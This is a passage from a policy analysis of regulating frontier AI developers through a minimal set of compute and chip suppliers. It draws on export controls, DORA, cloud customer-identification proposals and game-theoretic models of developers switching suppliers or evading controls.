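The United States has also tried approving data centres by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres in certain countries apply for advance approval. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a data centre that met strict physical and computer security requirements could then receive chips under one general authorisation, so its American suppliers no longer needed a separate licence for each shipment.

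Such a list names individual companies, as a cover does, but the companies choose to apply. A data centre applies because approval makes chips easier to buy. A supplier like E would be listed only if it wanted to join, and developer 7's dependence on it would not affect the decision.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended this kind of bargain to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it would have let companies and countries obtain large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally withdrew it.

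The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also makes knowing one's customers a condition of obtaining chips, but its scope is narrower. It changed how the bureau reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. An applicant must now show, among other things, that the buyer checks its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

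### The proposal to identify cloud customers

A more direct duty on cloud companies has been pending since January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal stems from two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who rented American servers to hide where their attacks came from. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a concern about foreigners who rented servers to train powerful models.

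Under the proposal, every American company that rented out basic computing infrastructure would have had to set up a customer identification programme to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, and to establish who ultimately owned the account. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had the same duties. A provider would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer paid for a training run that might produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department could have restricted the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of customers from a given country.

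The proposal did not select among suppliers. In the invented network, if all five suppliers were American and only developers 6 and 7 were foreign, all five suppliers would have needed an identification programme, but only C, D and E would have had a frontier developer to report. A and B would have had to check their customers without telling the regulator anything about developers 1 to 5. Egan and Heim's version, which applied only to customers above a computing threshold, would have spared providers most of this work.

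The public comment period ended in April 2024, and the department did not issue a final rule before the Biden administration left office. President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training runs but left the 2021 order in force. As of June 2026, American cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify customers. The November rule has since made customer checks necessary for many data centres abroad, but its purpose is to find companies from the listed countries. A Virginia cloud provider that rents chips to a French frontier developer, for example, has no new reason to report that developer.

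### Critical technology suppliers to banks

Financial regulators have gone further towards naming a small set of suppliers. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, addresses financial firms' dependence on outside technology companies. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate some of these companies as critical and supervise them directly.

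The authorities must consider four things: how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through a subcontractor counts, so an insurer that uses a software company whose product runs on Amazon's cloud relies partly on Amazon, even if it has no contract with Amazon.

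The process begins with a numerical screen. A provider passes one of its tests by supporting critical functions at a tenth or more of the financial firms in a category, such as banks. This test can separate providers when a category has thousands of firms. The invented network has only seven developers, so every supplier in it would pass, because even a single customer is 14 per cent of the total.

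The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, along with less obvious names such as Bloomberg, the software company SAP and the data centre operator Equinix. The list is very short compared with the roughly 20,000 financial firms to which DORA applies.

But it is not a cover, because a small bank that uses only a local provider may have no designated supplier, and the authorities need not add one to reach that bank. They also keep Google even though Amazon and Microsoft already serve the same banks. They designate each company on its own importance, whereas a cover depends on how the suppliers' customer lists overlap. Supplier E, which has only one customer, would probably fail any test of importance to the whole system, although developer 7 cannot be reached without it.

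Substitutability also means something different under DORA than in a cover. In a cover, C and D are substitutes because they already serve the same developers, so the regulator can choose either. Under DORA, a provider is substitutable if its customers could realistically move elsewhere, and it is more likely to be designated if they would find moving difficult. Financial regulators worry about this difficulty because banks couldn't easily replace a provider that failed. The same difficulty would help a regulator of AI developers, because a developer that can't easily leave a supplier has to take a threatened suspension seriously. DORA's fourth criterion, substitutability, might therefore help to break a tie between C and D better than a count of customers would.

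Three of DORA's other provisions bear on problems that the targeting rule has already met.

- Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to its supervisor. Regulators therefore have the customer lists that are missing for AI developers.
- An EU financial firm may use a critical provider from outside the Union only if the provider sets up a subsidiary inside it within a year of designation. If the invented network had such a law and developer 7 were at home, E would have to establish a local subsidiary or lose its customer. The regulator could then choose {A, C, E} again.
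- A company that supplies only its own corporate group cannot be designated. Copied into AI regulation, this exclusion would put Google's supply to its own laboratory beyond reach, along with most of the compute that Meta and xAI use.

DORA gives authorities limited powers over the providers they designate. They can demand information, inspect premises, make recommendations and fine providers that obstruct them. If a provider rejects a recommendation, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of its services. This strongest sanction depends on the authority that supervisors already had over the banks. An AI regulator that adopted the targeting rule to avoid supervising developers would have no equivalent authority over the suppliers' customers.

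The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury may designate a company if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The statutory test does not include substitutability, but the financial regulators consider it when they recommend companies to the Treasury.

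The British Treasury has the power to designate suppliers, but a year after the regime began it had designated none. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee pressed it to start with the major cloud and AI providers. The EU law requires its authorities to designate suppliers and update the list every year, while the British law leaves the decision to a minister.

| Scheme | What brings a supplier in | Suppliers bound | How substitutes count |
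|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cover | It helps to reach every developer with the fewest suppliers | As few as possible | One of two suppliers with the same customers can be left out |
| November 2026 US rule | The type of chip, the customer's headquarters and the amount of compute | Any number, not named | Not at all |
| January 2024 US proposal | It is an American cloud provider or resells for one | All of them | Not at all |
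| DORA | Its importance to EU finance | 19 on the first list | A provider that is hard to replace is more likely to be critical |
| UK regime | Its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence | None by January 2026 | Regulators consider it in their recommendations |

### Regulating the developers themselves

Financial regulators supervise technology suppliers in addition to banks, never instead of them. This raises a basic objection to the targeting rule, which is that a regulator could write to every frontier developer directly. Banks number in the thousands, but there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and the compute providers chosen to cover them belong largely to the same corporate groups as the developers. Developers could also give the regulator information on training data and safety tests, which cloud providers usually lack.

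The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law applies to any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, explain how they apply it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Regulators don't need a map of the supply network to apply either law, because both cover developers based on what they have trained.

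However, both laws rely heavily on developers to report their own training runs. A company that kept quiet about a large run might escape notice for some time, and one with no business in Europe or California may have no duty to report. Suppliers could help in such cases. Under Biden's AI order, American developers were to report their own large training runs to the government, and cloud providers were to report those of foreign customers, whom the government could not easily question.

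This is a good argument for duties on suppliers, but only part of it supports a minimum cover. A minimum cover can miss developers that nobody knows about, as the example of an eighth developer showed. Egan and Heim's threshold scheme and a domestic version of the January 2024 proposal would be better at finding them, because both would bind every provider that could host a large run.

A small set can be useful for covering foreign developers that the regulator already knows. Suppose developers 5 and 6 are abroad and the other five are at home. The regulator can supervise those five directly, so suppliers need to cover only developers 5 and 6. Either C or D serves both, so the number of regulated suppliers falls from three to one. Regulating both C and D would bring the regulated share to 60 per cent for developer 5 and 100 per cent for developer 6. It would no longer matter whether E was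 abroad, because the regulator could question developer 7 directly.

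## How developers' responses change the network

A regulator calculates a cover from the contracts that exist on one day. Once it publishes the list, the suppliers on it have duties that their competitors don't, and developers that dislike those duties have a reason to buy elsewhere. The rule's sixth premise is that developers will not change suppliers to avoid those duties.

### Escaping a cover in the invented network

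Suppose the regulator chooses {A, C, E}. Developers 3 and 4 buy from B, developer 6 buys from D, and developer 5 buys from both, so all four can move the rest of their business to unregulated suppliers they already use. Coverage would then fall from seven developers to three, because only developers 1, 2 and 7 have no unregulated supplier. With the larger set {A, B, D, E}, developers 5 and 6 can move everything to C, and coverage would fall to five.

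If a developer is willing to switch among its current suppliers, the regulator has to include all of them to keep it from avoiding regulation, whereas a cover needs only one. For each number of regulated suppliers, the table shows the set that keeps the most developers from avoiding regulation by switching.

| Suppliers regulated | Best set | Developers reached at first | Developers left after switching |
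|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | A, B | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, E | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | All | 7 | 7 |

The set {A, B, E} is not a cover, because it does not reach developer 6. But after developers respond, it still reaches five of them, while the minimum cover of the same size reaches three. Those five have no supplier outside the set, which is also why it was the best set of three for cutting developers off.

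These figures assume that developers stay with suppliers they already use. If developers 1, 2 and 7 were willing to sign new contracts with B or D, regulating {A, C, E} could reach no developers. Even regulating all five suppliers would fail once a sixth opened.

### A game in which the regulator moves first

This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond after seeing it. The regulator chooses which suppliers to regulate, and each developer then compares the burden of having a regulated supplier with the cost of leaving it.

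Suppose the cost of leaving is proportional to the compute a developer has to move. With the shares used earlier for the invented network, the proportion of its compute that a developer must move to escape {A, C, E} is 10 per cent for developer 3, 30 per cent for developer 6, 40 per cent for developer 5 and 50 per cent for developer 4. To escape {A, B, D, E}, it is 60 per cent for developer 5 and 70 per cent for developer 6. The table expresses the burden of regulation as the share of its compute that a developer could move for the same cost.

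| Burden of regulation | Developers left under {A, C, E} | Developers left under {A, B, D, E} |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 7 |
| 20% | 6 | 7 |
| 35% | 5 | 7 |
| 45% | 4 | 7 |
| 55% | 3 | 7 |
| 65% | 3 | 6 |
| 75% | 3 | 5 |

Developer 3, which has the smallest regulated share, is the first to leave the set's coverage. Requiring a minimum regulated share for each developer therefore makes a set more durable as well as more informative.

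The duties on suppliers that are most useful to a regulator are also the most likely to drive developers away. A developer loses little if its supplier reports the developer's name and a monthly total, and few would move their business to avoid that. A developer would have a stronger reason to move if its service could be suspended, or if detailed reports about it might reach a competitor.

Operations researchers call similar problems network interdiction. One side has a limited budget for blocking links in a network, such as an enemy's supply roads or a smuggling route, and the other side then takes the best remaining route. The value of blocking a link depends on how good the next-best route is, so blocking the busiest road may achieve little.

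The regulator's version is easy to write as an integer program. Each developer gets a variable that equals 1 if the developer stays within reach, and it can't exceed the variable of any of the developer's suppliers. For developer 5, this means y ≤ b, y ≤ c and y ≤ d. The regulator fixes the number of suppliers it will regulate and maximises the sum of the developers' variables. This works because each developer's choice is independent of the others', which is true only if the unregulated suppliers have room for everyone. If B could serve developer 3 or developer 4 but not both, the regulator would also have to work out which one would get the space.

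### Renting abroad

No government has yet tried the targeting rule on frontier developers, so the closest evidence comes from the controls on chip exports to China that the United States introduced in October 2022. Those controls are harsher than the targeting rule because they cut off Chinese developers' legal access to the best chips, whereas a developer under the rule could keep buying from a regulated supplier. A developer would therefore probably try less hard to escape a reporting duty than Chinese developers have tried to get around the export controls.

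One response was to rent the same chips in other countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented capacity to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed those sales in December 2025. Megaspeed did not exist when the controls began, so a dominating set calculated then could not have included it.

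The US government was slow to update its information about the network. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), its export enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips only in the summer of 2026, nearly four years after the controls began. They were responding to Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot released in July and that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems.

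Developers, by contrast, acted before the next rule took effect. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (12 November 2026), a Reuters report, described Chinese companies trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected Washington to restrict it. A large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so, and smaller AI laboratories were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The American rule on remote access took effect a week later. A regulator moves first in the game only if developers cannot predict its rules, and public bills and consultations make those rules easy to predict.

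Suppliers changed the network too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) collects reports from the two weeks after the rule that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks put related loans on hold. If a regulated supplier responds to its duties by dropping a customer, the regulator loses sight of that customer, just as it would if the customer had left.

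### A separate supply chain in China

Chinese developers have also started to replace American chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China and Nvidia shipped 678,000, 44 per cent fewer than Nvidia had shipped a year earlier, according to figures from the market research company IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7 per cent of the market.

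IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips is hard to reconcile with Grunewald's estimate for the H200. If both are right, nearly all the chips IDC counted were other models or arrived without the new licences.

Counting chips also makes Huawei look stronger than it is. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the United States' 6.89 million. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) drew the same distinction between the Chinese market as a whole and the training of the most advanced models.

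That distinction has begun to weaken. On 17 June 2026, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have used domestic chips for pre-training, the first and most demanding phase of training. About two weeks later, the Chinese company Meituan fully released a model that it had trained from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

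Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to its model card. About 48 billion of them are active for each token, or fragment of text. The model was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so LongCat-2.0 needed about 10²⁵ operations, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, it scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lower than Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

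A second example came in November, when China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) described pre-training a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei chips.

This matters more for the targeting rule than market share does. A regulator could not rely on Nvidia to cover the developer of a model like LongCat-2.0 through a chip vendor. It would have to include a Chinese company, which an American or European regulator has little power to bind. The export controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from China's chip industry, though they did not create that industry.

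### How many chips reached China illegally

Customer lists don't show the supply links through which chips reach China in breach of export controls. Estimates of how many chips do so differ widely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about as much computing power as xAI had at the time. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the figure implied by the 20,000-chip cluster in the first section, that would be more than 1.2 million H100s. The total computing power would be higher if many of the chips were newer.

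| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, for CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Published December 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

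Trade statistics are also consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having been diverted in 2024 and 2025 (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nvidia has given the lowest assessment, calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket" in October (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Its chief executive told the Senate on 3 December that smuggling happens and that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

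Much of the disagreement comes from undetected cases. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent. Public allegations alone, most of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate would be large compared with China's total supply, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents in two separate estimates. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

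A regulator therefore can't assume that a Chinese developer's known suppliers are its main ones. For example, Grunewald reports that Chinese financing documents suggest Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents, but if they are accurate, one of its suppliers is a company that a map of the AI industry probably wouldn't show.

### New chips and new providers in the West

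Western developers are changing the network even though they have no regulatory duty to avoid. They want more compute at a lower price, and one way to get it is to design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with combined computing power equal to 2 million H100s. That was twice the previous quarter's computing power and more than OpenAI's entire estimated capacity at the end of 2025. As such chips spread, regulating Nvidia covers a smaller share of the industry each year.

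New providers can appear just as quickly. A list of suppliers from July would have missed Volta, which was a week old when Anthropic signed with it in August. Either change would make an old cover less accurate, though neither was an attempt to avoid oversight.

### Training on another model's outputs

A developer can also gain capability without buying much compute. In distillation, it collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The answers usually come through an ordinary paid account, so the link is between two developers and does not appear in a network of compute suppliers.

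By a rough calculation, a compute provider would notice little of this. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a model the size of LongCat-2.0 could generate 10 billion tokens with about 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of what its training took. Training an existing model of the same size on that text would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations. A cluster at the threshold of the November 2026 US rule, about 760 H100s, could finish that training in roughly three hours.

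Suppose developer 6 in the invented network distils a model that belongs to developer 1. Supplier A sees developer 1 serving a customer as usual, and supplier C or D sees developer 6 run a short job. Both developers have a regulated supplier under {A, C, E}, but neither supplier has anything unusual to report. Only developer 1 is well placed to notice the distillation, because it can see the queries sent to its model. A regulator that wants to know about it would have to require developer 1 to report it directly.

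Distillation is a limited way for a developer to avoid oversight. The developer needs a capable model to start from, and it mostly gains abilities that another developer's model already has. A regulator that can see the largest training runs would still learn about new capabilities where they first arise, though it might misjudge how far behind the other developers are.

### What slows a switch

A chip shortage protects a cover, because an unregulated supplier with no spare capacity can't take new customers. In the invented network, developers 3 and 4 can leave A only if B has room for them. Chinese developers have faced such a shortage. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power. But a regulator can't count on a shortage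 to last, and every supplier has an incentive to end it.

Software ties developers to a chip vendor. Chu (2026) writes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, that for years programmers tuned the software that runs large models to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and that adapting it to other chips was slow and costly. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded in running finished models but were struggling with training.

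*TeleChat to Xing4* describes how China Telecom's engineers designed a model to suit Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other operations and at moving data in and out of memory. They gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10 per cent. A new way of dividing the model among 1,024 processors added about 14.5 per cent compared with a standard method.

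Much of this work only has to be done once. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's chips, and other developers can now use it for free. Each developer that switches reduces the work for those that switch later.

These software ties hold developers to chip vendors much more than to compute providers. A developer that moves from one Nvidia-based cloud to another can keep most of its code. Regulated vendors are therefore harder to avoid than regulated providers, though providers know more about their customers' work.

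Long contracts, such as Oracle's five-year deal with OpenAI, slow departures from regulated suppliers, but less than they seem to, because a growing developer can buy its additional compute elsewhere without breaking any contract. Suppose a developer gets all its compute from a regulated supplier, its needs quadruple every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, and it buys all additional compute from unregulated suppliers. The regulated supplier's share of its compute falls to 50 per cent after six months and 25 per cent after a year.

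Building a large data centre takes longer, usually a year or more including the power connection, so a developer that wants to supply itself has to plan well ahead. Changing an entire chip supply takes longer still. Nearly four years passed between the first controls and LongCat-2.0. A cover of chip vendors might therefore last for years, while a cover of compute providers could start to fail within months.

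### How often to recalculate

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues and few chips go out of use, the chips sold in the past 12 months make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power in use. A year-old map of the network therefore covers less than half of today's capacity. Yearly updates, which the EU requires for critical technology suppliers to banks, would be too slow here.

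Recalculating the minimum dominating set every three months seems reasonable, since 90 days is also the notice period in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX. Most of the work would be collecting the contracts. A regulator could reduce that work by requiring the suppliers it regulates to report when a frontier developer joins, leaves or sharply cuts its purchases. A sharp cut would suggest that the developer had moved elsewhere, though the regulator wouldn't learn where from the report.

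Some apparent changes will be corrections to the data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded an error in the handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated Epoch's total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. A regulator should check whether a contract has really changed before imposing duties on a new company.

Frequent recalculation can also make escape easier if the regulator drops suppliers too readily. Suppose it regulates {A, C, E} and developers 3, 4, 5 and 6 leave for B and D. That leaves C with no frontier customers, so the new minimum cover is {A, B, D, E} and the regulator releases C from its duties. Developers 5 and 6 can then return to C. The regulator adds C and releases D, which now has no frontier customers, and the two developers can move back to D. They can repeat this for as long as the regulator keeps releasing the supplier they have just left.

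Keeping both C and D in the set ends the cycle but means regulating all five suppliers. A regulator could sensibly add suppliers quickly and release them slowly, perhaps only after a year without a frontier customer. The set would then tend to grow beyond the minimum.

### Whether regulation entrenches the largest suppliers

Duties that apply only to selected suppliers should help the ones left out. Nvidia's experience in China is an extreme case. Its shipments fell by about 530,000 chips between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while Huawei's rose by up to 270,000. But the controls on Nvidia's chips stopped sales, and a reporting duty would have a much weaker effect.

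Regulation could also favour large suppliers. Some compliance costs, such as a reporting system and the staff to run it, are the same for every supplier. If these came to $5 million a year, they would take 0.01% of revenue from a provider with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% from one with revenue of $50 million. Supplier E, which has only one frontier customer, might give up frontier work. If developer 7 then moved to A, the minimum cover would shrink from three suppliers to two, A and either C or D. This would look like an improvement in the regulator's figures, even though the market had become more concentrated and A more powerful.

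Official attention can also work as an endorsement. Grunewald describes the Cloud Partner label that Nvidia gave Megaspeed as a public stamp of approval. Cautious customers might likewise prefer a cloud provider under government supervision, especially one held to strict security requirements. Suppliers might then ask to join the set, and the regulator would be giving the suppliers it chose a commercial advantage.

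The regulator might prefer a concentrated market, because it can cover one with few suppliers. Suppose a competition authority wanted to split A into two companies, one serving developers 1 and 3 and the other serving developers 2 and 4. The minimum cover would rise from three suppliers to four, since developers 1 and 2 would no longer share a supplier. The AI regulator would have a reason to oppose the split, even if the split lowered prices for all four developers. A government could limit this conflict by leaving decisions about mergers and break-ups entirely to its competition authority, and by judging the AI regulator on how many developers it reaches instead of how few suppliers it needs.
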